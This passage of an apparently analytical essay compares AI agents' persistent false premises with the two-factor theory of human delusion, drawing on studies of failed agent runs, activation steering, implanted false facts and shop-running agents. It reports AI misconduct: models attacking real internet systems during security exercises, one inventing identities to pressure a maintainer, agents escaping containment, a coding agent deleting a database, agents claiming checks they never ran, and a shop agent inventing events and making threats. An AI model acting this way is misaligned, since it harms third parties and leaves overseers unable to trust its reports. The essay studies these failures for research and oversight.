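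Beckmann and colleagues could identify only about 13% of intersections as reliably represented inside the shortest-route model, so the original poor verdict on that model seems to stand. The two taxi models both made illegal turns, but for different reasons, and nobody could have told from the turns alone which reason applied to which model.

### Delusional bias

Machine-learning researchers already use the word "delusional" for another kind of inconsistency. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) describes a fault in Q-learning, a common method by which programs learn from rewards. For each action in each situation, the program estimates a value, the total reward that will follow. It updates each value as if it will take the action with the highest estimated value in the next situation. In large problems it can't store every value separately,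 so it calculates them from a formula with a limited number of adjustable settings. The formula may make some combinations of choices impossible.

Their example works like a corridor of four rooms. In each room, the program can go on or stop. Going on from room 4 pays 2. Stopping in room 1 pays 0.3 and has a 10% chance of sending the program to room 4. The formula gives these values in the two middle rooms:

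- Room 2: going on is worth 0.8x, and stopping is worth 0.
- Room 3: going on is worth −x, and stopping is worth 0.

The program will go on from room 2 only if x is positive and from room 3 only if x is negative, so no value of x lets it walk the whole corridor. The best it can do is stop in room 1 and go on if it lands in room 4, which is worth 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average.

Q-learning doesn't find this solution. It raises the value of going on from room 2 because it assumes it will also go on from room 3. But raising that value pushes x up, which makes going on from room 3 look worse. The program settles on a compromise where it also stops in room 4, and it earns only 0.3.

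Lu and colleagues argue that more data and larger networks don't remove the problem. They propose tracking which choices each value depends on and discarding values that depend on incompatible choices. *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version that penalises such conflicts and needs less computation. It improved results on a variety of Atari games, sometimes by a lot, which suggests that the problem arises in practice.

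Despite its name, delusional bias isn't much like a monothematic delusion. The program's value estimates assume choices that it could never make together, whereas "Alex has my message" could easily have been true and fitted well with the agent's other beliefs. A check for conflicts between beliefs could catch delusional bias but would miss the mistake about Alex.

### Harmless goals and false premises

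The difference between a false premise and a wrong goal matters for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want. Developers can test a model's goals by asking whether it would attack a real company or watching whether it refuses to. A model could sincerely refuse in every test and still attack a real company it mistook for part of an exercise. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats an AI's epistemology, including its prior probabilities, as a design choice separate from its goals.

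This can matter in ordinary work too. Techzine reports that a coding agent at the software company PocketOS ran into a problem with its login credentials while working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system used for testing. It tried to solve the problem by itself and, within seconds, deleted an entire database and its backups. If the agent thought the deletion would affect only the test copy, the damage came from a false premise, and a test of its goals might have found nothing wrong. If it never considered what else the deletion might affect, it was careless.

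The best-documented cases involve models that treated the real internet as a simulation. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, and it later found a fourth. All four happened during security exercises in which the model had to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of text. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

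Anthropic at first thought that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Some of Claude's reasoning supports this. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Claude recognised that one action would be an attack on the real internet and was "not okay", but then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead. On this reading, Claude's goals were acceptable and only its premise was wrong.

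Anthropic has since withdrawn that explanation. Its researchers restarted the models from points in the original runs, sometimes after editing the evidence the models saw. This comes close to correcting the belief without changing the goal or the planner, and the models responded differently.

| Model | What it believed, judging by its reasoning | What the reruns showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | Clearer signs of reality made little difference, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
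| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company that the exercise allowed it to attack | It attacked much less often when clues suggested that nobody had authorised this |
| An internal research model | It was using a replica of the whole internet | It had stopped during the incident once it realised the truth, but it kept attacking in most reruns |

Opus 4.7 best fits the idea of a false premise, although its mistake was about permission, not reality. It acted differently when it had better information about permission. It was still reckless, because it almost never questioned whether it had permission to attack a company it knew was real.

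Mythos 5 fits much less well. If its belief that it was in a simulation had been the main cause, evidence against that belief should have changed its behaviour. Clearer evidence made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking. More than once, when it found signs that its environment was real, it remarked that its next step would succeed either way.

When Anthropic showed the results of individual actions to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the history of the run, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the model's trouble wasn't simply an inability to read the evidence. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task. A goal can therefore help to produce a false premise. If an investigator corrects one convenient belief, the agent may adopt another.

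A sincere belief wouldn't entirely excuse the model either. Someone who thinks a gun is probably unloaded still shouldn't point it at a person and pull the trigger. An agent's estimate of how likely a target is to be real is a belief, but how much risk it will accept is closer to a matter of its goals. Two agents can agree completely about the facts even if one stops at a 1% chance of serious harm and the other carries on at 40%.

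Other incidents in 2026 had different causes. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately turned on internet access. Mythos 5 invented online identities and tried to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. Separately, OpenAI's agents found their own way out of containment. The agents in these incidents may have acted partly on a mistaken belief that they were in a simulation, but the reported facts don't show this.

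This problem is difficult to test for safely. In a simulated version of the misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated, and this time they were right. The test doesn't show what they would do if they believed the same thing on the real internet, or whether they would notice their mistake.

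## Whether a bad input is enough, or contrary evidence must also be ignored

When an agent fails because of a false premise, it may never have received evidence against that premise, which a one-factor theorist can easily accept. Or it may have received good evidence against it and kept the premise anyway, as two-factor theorists would expect.

Made-up figures show how much the evidence should have lowered the confidence of the agent that waited for Alex Turner. Suppose the agent was 95% sure that Alex had its question, or odds of 19 to 1. The conversation header then showed Mike Chen's name. Suppose this was 200 times more likely if the message had gone to the wrong person than if it had gone to Alex. The odds that Alex had the question should fall to 19 to 200, a probability of about 9%. On the one-factor account, an agent that takes in the name should look for Alex. If it takes in the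 name and is still almost sure that Alex has the question, it has a second fault.

The two accounts are a little closer than this suggests, because Maher expected normal people to cling to their explanations too. So the test is whether an agent resists evidence more than a normal reasoner would. It also matters whether the agent took in the evidence at all, which a log often doesn't show.

### Ninety-five failed runs

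Wang and colleagues, who traced the run with Alex Turner, also examined 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In most runs, the agents had to answer questions by searching the web, reading files or writing code. A language model read each log, identified the earliest fault that led to the failure, and looked for anything that contradicted the resulting error before the run ended or the system gave its wrong answer.

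It found contrary evidence in 68 runs:

- In 41, an agent had the evidence in its input, but no agent mentioned it.
- In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued unchanged.
- In 7, agents acted on it, although the run still failed.

In the one remaining run, presumably no agent saw the evidence. The 19 runs fit the two-factor account best, because an agent can't have overlooked evidence it mentioned. In one case, an agent checking the work noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. The 41 runs are harder to interpret, because an agent that doesn't mention evidence may have missed it or dismissed it.

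In the 88 runs where the researchers could measure when the fault entered, it typically did so 18% of the way through, so the agents had plenty of time to recover. A problem was flagged in 29 of the 95 runs, and agents responded in some way in 34, usually with a new plan or another attempt. Four responses removed part of the false state, and none removed all of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the trouble, so the agents soon got stuck again in a slightly different way. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) use the psychologists' term "monitoring without control" for a system that has signals about its own reliability but doesn't use them to choose its actions.

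Only 20 of the 95 faults began with a bad input from outside, such as a faulty tool, a defective brief or a bad handover between agents. A few of these are good examples of the one-factor account. A manager agent gave its team a garbled version of the task, or a different task altogether, and the team never saw the real question. In 40 other runs, an agent made a wrong decision although it had adequate information. In 25, it made up a fact or claimed a check it hadn't done, and in 10 it misread or dropped an observation. But a one-factor theorist could also count many of the made-up facts as bad inputs, because later steps relied on them.

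The language model also judged which safeguards would have reached each fault.

| Safeguard | Runs it would have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents didn't use | 70 | 11 |
| A statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 41 | 17 |
| A rule for ending stalled runs | 38 | 14 |
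| A recorded source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |

Restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the brief or the stopping rule, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again.

Recording a source for every fact helps keep out false premises, and an independent judge evaluates the beliefs that the agents failed to evaluate. Each safeguard would have helped in many of the runs, as we'd expect if these failures needed both a false premise and a failure to correct it. But this doesn't show that the failure to correct it was abnormal. It is also a judgement that the safeguards would have helped, since nobody reran the agents with them in place.

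### Why the failed runs can't settle it

We can't learn from the study how often agents ignore contrary evidence, because it includes only failures. Suppose agents meet contrary evidence in 1,000 runs, use it and succeed in 900, and ignore it and fail in 100. Someone who looks only at the failures will see agents ignore the evidence every time, even though they used it in 90% of the runs. Wang and colleagues' data contain signs of such recoveries. In 11 runs, human annotators blamed an earlier step than the language model did, and in most of these the agent had repaired the earlier error before a different one caused the failure.

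Some agents may also have been stopped before they could use the evidence. Sixteen of the 29 runs by one system, Magentic-One, ended when a content filter stopped the agent in charge. The surrounding software then printed an answer that no agent had given.

The runs come from collections published in 2025, so they are weak evidence about today's best agents. The annotator was a Claude model, and Wang and colleagues report no measure of how well its judgements agree with people's. It placed the fault within one step of the human annotators' choice in 59% of the runs where they could compare the two. It also read each log with the information that the run had failed, and hindsight can make a clue look more obvious than it was at the time.

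### Search agents with a wrong suggestion

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, avoided the problem of selecting failures by planting the false idea themselves and recording every kind of outcome. They wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so no model could already know the answers. One question was who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". Three documents, presented as first-hand records from the time, supported the right author, and three later ones supported someone else.

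The agent could take up to eight actions, searching the collection by keyword or opening documents. In some trials, the user added that they believed the wrong author was the answer but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. Xiao and Yu recorded whether a search returned a document supporting the right author, whether the agent opened one, and what it finally answered.

The table shows how much the wrong suggestion reduced each rate, in percentage points. The last column shows how often the agent still gave the wrong author in trials where it opened contrary evidence, first without the suggestion and then with it.

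| Model | Correct answers | Found contrary evidence | Opened it | Still wrong after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | −55.5 | −55.0 | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | −41.0 | −42.5 | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | −9.5 | −32.5 | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 0 | −1.5 | 1% → 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 0 | −1.0 | 5% → 18% |
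| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change | 0–1% → 0–1% |

The same suggestion misled different models at different stages. The two GPT models mostly failed to find the contrary evidence. Qwen3-Next usually found it but often didn't open it. MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 found it in about three-quarters of trials, with or without the suggestion, and nearly always opened it when they found it. They were still more likely to give the wrong answer with the suggestion than without it.

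Xiao and Yu don't discuss delusions, so any comparison with Coltheart and Davies's seventh step, where a person checks a hypothesis against the evidence, is an inference. The closest match to a failure at that step is an error made after reading the evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't seem to fail this way. In the 66 trials where it received the wrong suggestion and still opened contrary evidence, it never gave the suggested answer. It is more like a husband who would accept that the woman is his wife if she described their wedding, but never asks her to.

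A one-factor theorist could say that GPT-5.6 Luna reasoned normally and failed to find evidence because its search tool was unhelpful. With the wrong suggestion, the model put the suggested name in 79% of its searches, up from 14%. Searching for the name is a natural way to check somebody's guess, but a keyword search mostly returns documents that mention the name.

The errors after reading are better evidence for a second factor, but they aren't conclusive, because the documents conflict and a model might side with the user out of deference. When Xiao and Yu asked the models to state their own hypothesis before searching, accuracy clearly changed in only one of the nine models. This weakens the parallel with a patient, whose false idea is his own, though the comparison isn't exact because the models' hypotheses differed in content from the user's.

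### The same disturbance in two systems

The two-factor account of Capgras delusion relies on evidence from patients who lack the normal response to familiar faces but have no delusion. An equivalent test for software would be to expose two systems to the same disturbance and see whether only one accepts the false idea. Xiao and Yu's results are roughly of this kind, since one suggestion misled six models and had no clear effect on three others. But those models differ in size, design and training, and any of these differences could explain the results.

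A better test would use two copies of the same model. Researchers could impair belief evaluation in one copy, then give both the same false idea and good evidence against it. On the two-factor account, only the impaired copy should keep the false idea. If both copies keep it, the impairment wasn't necessary. The researchers would also have to check that the impaired copy reasons normally without the false idea, because otherwise they might have damaged its reasoning in general.

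Several recent experiments come close to parts of this test. They alter a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can find a pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as bread, and add it while the model is working. The text stays the same, so the disturbance has no visible source. This makes it more like the missing bodily response in Capgras delusion than a false note is.

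### Models that defend the false idea

Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, altered the internal state of six models so that they mistook what the user had asked for. For example, a model whose prompt requested a haiku about a cellphone would reason that the user wanted one about a quark, and then write it. When asked to quote the request, it would misquote it as asking for a haiku about a quark. Ou could reliably score the answers of four models, which wrote about the wrong topic 99% of the time.

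Telling the models the truth hardly helped. When a warning named the right topic, only 3% of answers dropped the wrong one completely. In one model, 46% of the reasoning after this warning included a story that the user had made a mistake or asked for a correction.

This closely resembles a Capgras patient explaining away his wife's knowledge of their past. But all of the models accepted the false idea, so the experiment has no counterpart to the patients without a delusion. A one-factor theorist could also defend the models' reasoning. If you clearly remember a request for a quark and then read that it was for a cellphone, it's reasonable to suspect the user changed their mind. The natural comparison is an unaltered model that reads a real request about a quark, followed by the same warning. If it switches to the cellphone, the altered models are resisting the evidence more than a normal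 model would.

Lindsey (2026) reports a milder case in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey forced Claude Opus 4.1 to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before the answer, the model was more likely to claim the word as its own and make up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the answer had no such effect.

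The one-factor account explains this well. The model seems to check its earlier activations to see what it had intended, and Lindsey had given it false evidence of an intention. In one example, the model noticed that its reason was bizarre and withdrew it, so it could still evaluate the idea after accepting the disturbance.

Models also make up reasons for altered decisions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) changed two small models' internal tendency to use a software tool, which reversed 7–79% of their decisions, depending on the model and the test. One model, asked to play a song when its only tool controlled the volume, normally said it couldn't. After the change, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Because the researchers altered the decision directly, this tells us less about how models evaluate beliefs, but it does show that a fluent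 explanation isn't good evidence of how a model reached its conclusion.

### Models that notice or recover

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models could recover from a disturbance to their activations. They strengthened an unrelated concept in the activations while each model explained everyday and academic topics. They adjusted the strength for each concept so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100, which made the effects similar across models. One model, asked how to calculate a probability, began to describe standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better answer.

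That model, Llama-3.3-70B, openly corrected itself and improved its answer in 3.8% of trials. The other four did so in less than 1%. This comparison is structured like the clinical one, but even the best model rarely recovered, and the models again differ in several ways at once.

McKenzie and colleagues then disabled 26 internal features of Llama-3.3-70B that seemed linked to self-correction. Successful corrections fell from 3.8% to 2.8%, while disabling randomly chosen features didn't reduce them. This is closer to the ideal test because it compares one model with and without an impairment. But the effect is small, and drifting off topic isn't the same as holding a false belief. The researchers also don't claim to have found a distinct monitoring system.

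They also found that the model could correct itself without sensing the disturbance. An undisturbed copy, given the off-topic text as the start of its own answer, corrected itself more often than the disturbed model did (7–13.5% of the time, against 2–3%). About 95% of the undisturbed copy's corrections worked, compared with about half of the disturbed model's. So the disturbance both caused the error and made it harder to correct.

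A disturbance meant to act only as the first factor may also damage belief evaluation, which would make the two factors hard to separate in software. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) steered models towards wrong answers and found that hallucination made up a larger share of their faulty reasoning as the steering became stronger. A fair test would need a disturbance weak enough to suggest the false idea without disrupting the model's reasoning about it.

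Other experiments test only whether a model notices the disturbance. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compares versions of one model, Gemma 3 27B. The researchers told each version that they might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. The version without assistant training reported one in about 40% of trials, whether or not a thought had been injected. The finished assistant gave no false alarms, but it detected only 10.8% of the injections at the setting used for this comparison. When the researchers removed the assistant's tendency to refuse requests, it detected 63.8% but gave false alarms in 7.3% of the trials without an injection.

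These versions have the same design and size, so comparing them isolates the effect of training better than comparing unrelated models would. The comparison shows that training can determine whether a model detects a disturbance. However, detecting a strange thought doesn't mean a model would reject a false one. The researchers had also warned the models, whereas nobody warns a Capgras patient that his response to his wife is about to disappear.

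### Could it be ordinary inattention?

A one-factor theorist can reply that agents overlook evidence because they can't attend to everything, just as people overlook a line in a long document. If a normal agent would also have missed the evidence, missing it is not a second factor, because a factor has to be abnormal.

Some results support this reply. Many agents in the failed runs never mentioned the contrary evidence, as we'd expect if they had missed it. Simple reminders can also help agents a lot, whereas Capgras patients don't usually recover because someone advises them to consider the evidence. When Xiao and Yu told GLM-5 to look for evidence against its leading hypothesis, its accuracy rose by 30 points, although it opened contrary evidence barely more often than before. It could evidently use the evidence once prompted. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it noticed itself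 drifting raised its rate of successful correction from 3.8% to 14.8%.

Reminders don't always work, though. The instruction that helped GLM-5 made MiniMax M2.5 open contrary evidence more often but lowered its accuracy by 10.5 points, so its errors apparently didn't come from paying too little attention to the evidence.

The amount of material isn't always the problem either. In a separate experiment, Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten search steps that led to a dead end, or an equally long record of irrelevant steps. Qwen3-Next always found a productive line of search when it had no record, compared with 87% of the time after the irrelevant steps and only 23.5% after the dead end. So length accounts for 13 points of the drop, and the content of the record for the other 63.5. In seven other models, the dead end had a smaller effect and length had none. Similarly, shortening the record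 rarely eliminated the household agents' belief inertia.

An agent may also register something without mentioning it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Introspection* that a Qwen model normally denied that anyone had tampered with its activations, even though its internal layers carried clear signs of the tampering. After the model read a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, it reported the tampering 39.9% of the time, up from 0.3%, with hardly any more false alarms. The agents' silence in those 41 failed runs is therefore weak evidence that they failed to notice the contrary evidence.

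Language models draw on earlier words through a mechanism also called "attention". It differs from human attention, but Ou's measurements of it are relevant. The altered models attended more strongly to the true topic than before, but this had no effect on their answers, so their failure seems to have come after attention in this technical sense.

A more direct test would be to give an agent equally prominent evidence for and against its premise. A merely overloaded agent should miss both kinds equally often, while one protecting its premise should mainly miss the evidence against it. Selective neglect still wouldn't refute the one-factor account, because healthy people also tend to favour evidence that supports their views. To refute it, researchers would have to show that the agent does this more than normal agents do.

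The three Claude models that resisted the wrong suggestion had the same documents and the same limit on their actions as the models that went wrong, so the task itself did not make the errors unavoidable. However, these three may simply have more capacity for attention.

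## Whether agents' false beliefs are fixed

Patients with delusions keep believing them even when family and doctors argue against them. A critic could say that agents' false beliefs are not fixed in this way. An agent might drop a false belief as soon as it meets good evidence against it, or it might have no stable beliefs and make a new guess at each step. Agents might also err at random, and a string of errors might look like conviction only because people study the runs that went badly.

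Some of the experiments already described support the critic. GPT-5.6 Sol never gave the user's wrong answer after opening a document that contradicted that answer. The household agents that ignored what they saw changed their beliefs, which were only one action old, when researchers described the true state. If most errors are like these, agents don't have the fixed false beliefs that theories of delusion explain.

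We can tell these possibilities apart. An agent that responds well to evidence should give up false beliefs often and true ones rarely, while an agent with no stable beliefs should give up both about equally often. If agents err at random, a mistake at one step should not change the chance of a mistake at the next.

### Beliefs reconstructed from logs

Song and Cai tracked agents' errors step by step in puzzles, a simulated household, customer service for a shop and an airline, and several other settings. For each setting, they fixed in advance a procedure that works out from the log, without looking inside the model, what the agent takes the situation to be. The result has up to seven parts, including the agent's progress, its beliefs about the environment, what it has looked up and what it plans to do next. In the household, the beliefs concern the rooms and what the agent is carrying,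 and the game's own log records the true state of both.

The gap between local validity and fidelity was often large. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, it peaked at 0.857 at the steps where agents drew intermediate conclusions. If every action at those steps was valid, average fidelity was 0.143. In the airline tasks, the gap was 0.62–0.68.

The GAIA figure may exaggerate how much the agents got wrong, because it measures their beliefs against the benchmark's answer. An agent halfway through a question may have an incomplete picture, and so be far from that answer, without believing anything false. For example, it may have looked up only one of the three dates it needs.

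Errors also came in clusters. If an agent is wrong at 10% of its steps and its errors are independent, the chance that any given five steps in a row are all wrong is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. In the shop tasks, a model with independent errors matched the average error rate but predicted too few clusters and too few large ones. A model in which the chance of an error depends on whether the previous step was wrong did better. Rewording or reformatting the tasks hardly changed these patterns, so they don't seem to be caused by the phrasing.

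This is evidence against agents erring at random, but it doesn't show that they cling to false beliefs. An agent may also make several mistakes in a row because it has reached a hard part of a task. In the shop, the difficulty of the task predicted later errors about as well as early warning signs in the agent's record did.

### Agents that leave true beliefs too

The household result is the best evidence for the critic. Agents left incorrect states with a probability of 0.97 and successful ones with a probability of 0.82. False beliefs were therefore slightly easier to leave than true ones, when they should have been harder to leave if they trapped agents. Song and Cai conclude that the agents' beliefs were shallow.

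If these are probabilities per step, an incorrect state lasted 1/0.97, or about 1.03, steps on average, so long fixations must have been very rare. For every incorrect state that lasted 81 steps, the length of the wait for Alex Turner, there would have to be about 2,600 that lasted only one.

The agents don't seem to have been good at weighing evidence either, or they would have kept their successful states for longer. If an agent only moved between right and wrong at these rates, it would be wrong 0.82/(0.82 + 0.97) of the time, or about 46%, without ever being stuck. That looks more like an agent with no stable beliefs than one with fixed false beliefs. But some moves out of successful states may have been harmless, if the agent had finished one part of the task and started on the next.

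A reconstruction from logs can miss a fixed belief. A state has several parts, so an agent can leave an incorrect state when one part changes and still keep the premise that matters. The log also records the agent's actions, and it isn't always clear from those what the agent believed. An agent that opens a drawer may think the knife is there or may just be looking around. Song and Cai didn't give agents evidence against particular beliefs, so we can't tell from the rates whether the agents were persuaded or their beliefs simply drifted.

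### The search for tea

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) describes a more persistent error by an agent playing the video game *Pokémon Blue*. A thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes he wants tea, which doesn't exist in the original game. The model seems to have learned about the remakes in training. It concluded several times that it needed the tea, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

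Part of this persistence was reasonable. Suppose the agent was 95% sure that it needed the tea (odds of 19 to 1) and thought the tea was equally likely to be in any of 100 places. If it searches 50 of them and finds nothing, the odds only halve, to 9.5 to 1, and it should still be about 90% sure. The agent would have discovered its mistake much faster by offering the guard a lemonade than by searching for tea that didn't exist.

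The agent's records made such errors worse. Every 100 turns, the software replaced the record of recent actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries. The agent also kept a list of goals. Once a false statement got into the goals and summaries, it could take a very long time to undo, and the agent might keep pursuing something impossible. The agent once reasoned that a guard might move if it walked into a house and out again. A second copy of Gemini reviewed the play every 25 turns, partly to catch mistakes like these, but *Gemini 2.5* lists this reviewer among the causes of the fixations.

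For the next run, the agent's instructions were to play as a complete newcomer and ignore what it knew about the game. It then avoided several of the earlier errors, although it may also have lost some useful knowledge. This fits the one-factor account, because removing the source of the false idea seems to have removed much of the problem. A better test for a second factor would have been to tell the agent mid-search that this version of the game has no tea.

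### The shopkeeper in a blue blazer

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent using Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. People from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the shelves. On 31 March the agent described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. That night it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

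Staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and the agent tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then realized that the date was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting with security that never took place, in which it was told that someone had altered it as a joke so that it would believe it was a person. It gave the staff this explanation, went back to running the shop and stopped claiming to be human.

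This looks more like a delusion than any of the other cases. The belief was wildly implausible, and the agent first responded to correction by adding more false details. Its instructions contained evidence against the belief, since they called it "a digital agent", but they also gave it a name, an email address and a "home office". A second false belief ended the first by explaining it away. Maher might have recognised this, since the agent seems to have needed an explanation for its odd behaviour and settled down once it had one. But the episode lasted only about a day, and Anthropic doesn't know what set it off or how the agent recovered.

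Some false beliefs at the shop also didn't last. In a second phase, which Anthropic (2025) described that December, newer Claude models ran the business. One of them, acting as chief executive, was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, but cancelled the plan when an employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper likewise backed down when someone said it had no authority to hire a security guard.

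An agent that changes its mind easily can also be talked into false beliefs. The shopkeeper believed a staff member who claimed, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. It then confused choosing the name with choosing the person and announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job. The people overseeing the project had to reverse this.

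### False facts trained into models

Researchers have also given models false beliefs on purpose, which makes it easier to test how firmly the models hold them. In synthetic document finetuning, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents as if a false claim were true, and researchers train another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this for 24 false claims, one at a time, with about 40,000 documents for each. They mainly used Llama 3.3 70B.

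One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see how far the belief spread, the researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven and to estimate what a bakery spends to maintain its equipment. Models trained this way usually relied on their false facts even in such indirect tasks, unless the facts were blatantly false.

Most of the beliefs also survived a challenge. When the researchers told a model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles, its belief weakened only slightly. In debates with another model, it often tried to persuade its opponent. Extra thinking made little difference. When the researchers repeated the training with Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason at length, it changed sides during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer it acknowledged that 350°F was the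 common advice and still chose 450°F.

Slocum and colleagues tested how well the beliefs fitted in with the rest of a model's knowledge by training a probe, a simple classifier, to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, and also used 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They tested the probe on each of the 60 facts after training it on the other 59.

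| Kind of false fact | Example | Could the probe tell it was false? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's knowledge ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No, in every case |
| Event before the model's knowledge ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | Not in 3 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
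| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

So a model can hold a false belief firmly, but the pattern is nearly the reverse of that in delusions. Training a model to believe a false fact worked better the more probable the model had rated it beforehand, and models often abandoned blatantly false beliefs under criticism. A Capgras patient, by contrast, is firmly convinced of something that nearly everyone finds absurd.

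Firmness alone isn't a sign of faulty belief evaluation either. Someone who had read 40,000 documents that said to bake cakes at 450°F would probably not give in to one opponent in a debate. That person would be misinformed, as the one-factor account requires, but might still be reasoning soundly.

Another of the experiments looks more like a second factor. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document, warning that it was false and meant to mislead language models. When asked directly, the models easily recognised such documents as untrustworthy. Yet training on them implanted the belief almost as well as training without the notice, except when the belief was blatantly false. It may be wrong to call this a failure of evaluation, though, because this kind of training doesn't require a model to judge a document before learning from it.

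The implanted beliefs also have limits that simple questions don't reveal. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up mineral or river. A model whose false belief looks monothematic may therefore have wider damage to its knowledge, whereas a Capgras patient's other knowledge may be intact.

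*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether an implanted belief could change what a model learns later. Models that learn to cheat on their training tasks sometimes start to misbehave in other ways. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents saying that such cheating was compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. If the model had fully accepted this, learning to cheat should not have led it to misbehave in other ways, but it still did. But this belief was partly about values, so the result may not apply to purely factual beliefs.

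### Patients who don't act on their delusions

Coltheart and colleagues note that people who claim to be Jesus or Napoleon rarely try to contact their disciples or troops, like the Capgras patients who never look for the real spouse. Other patients do act on their delusions, sometimes with tragic results. Patients may differ in this way because action depends on motives as well as beliefs, and many patients' emotions are disturbed too. But agents usually act on their false premises. One waited for Alex, another searched for tea, and a third emailed security.

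The contrast is partly due to how we find cases. Patients tell us about their delusions, but we would probably not notice a false belief that an agent never acted on, and Song and Cai's reconstruction could miss it too. Some of the contrast is probably real, though, because an agent usually has a task to finish and little reason not to act on its beliefs.

What a model says can also conflict with what it does. The model trained to believe in an inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This is the reverse of what happens in some patients, who assert a delusion but do not act on it.

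The two-factor account is about why a person accepts an idea and keeps it, whether or not they act on it. It could therefore apply to the beliefs that guide an agent even if, as some philosophers think, delusions aren't really beliefs.

The difference matters more for correction, because acting on a belief produces evidence about it. A husband who believes his wife is missing but never looks for her won't discover that there is nobody to find. An agent that edits an out-of-date settings file can see that the program hasn't changed. Agents should therefore get more chances than patients to learn that they are wrong, unless the false belief leads them to do nothing, as it does for the agent waiting for Alex.

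### Beliefs kept only in notes

An agent's premise about its current task is probably in the conversation, a summary or its notes, since models rarely learn such premises in training. The agent may lose the premise when that text disappears, so it seems odd to call the belief fixed.

Experiments with prompts suggest that beliefs of this kind are often shallow. Slocum and colleagues also tried to persuade models of false facts with text alone, using the best of 20 prompts for each fact. The models applied the false facts in related tasks, much as the specially trained models did, but often abandoned them when challenged.

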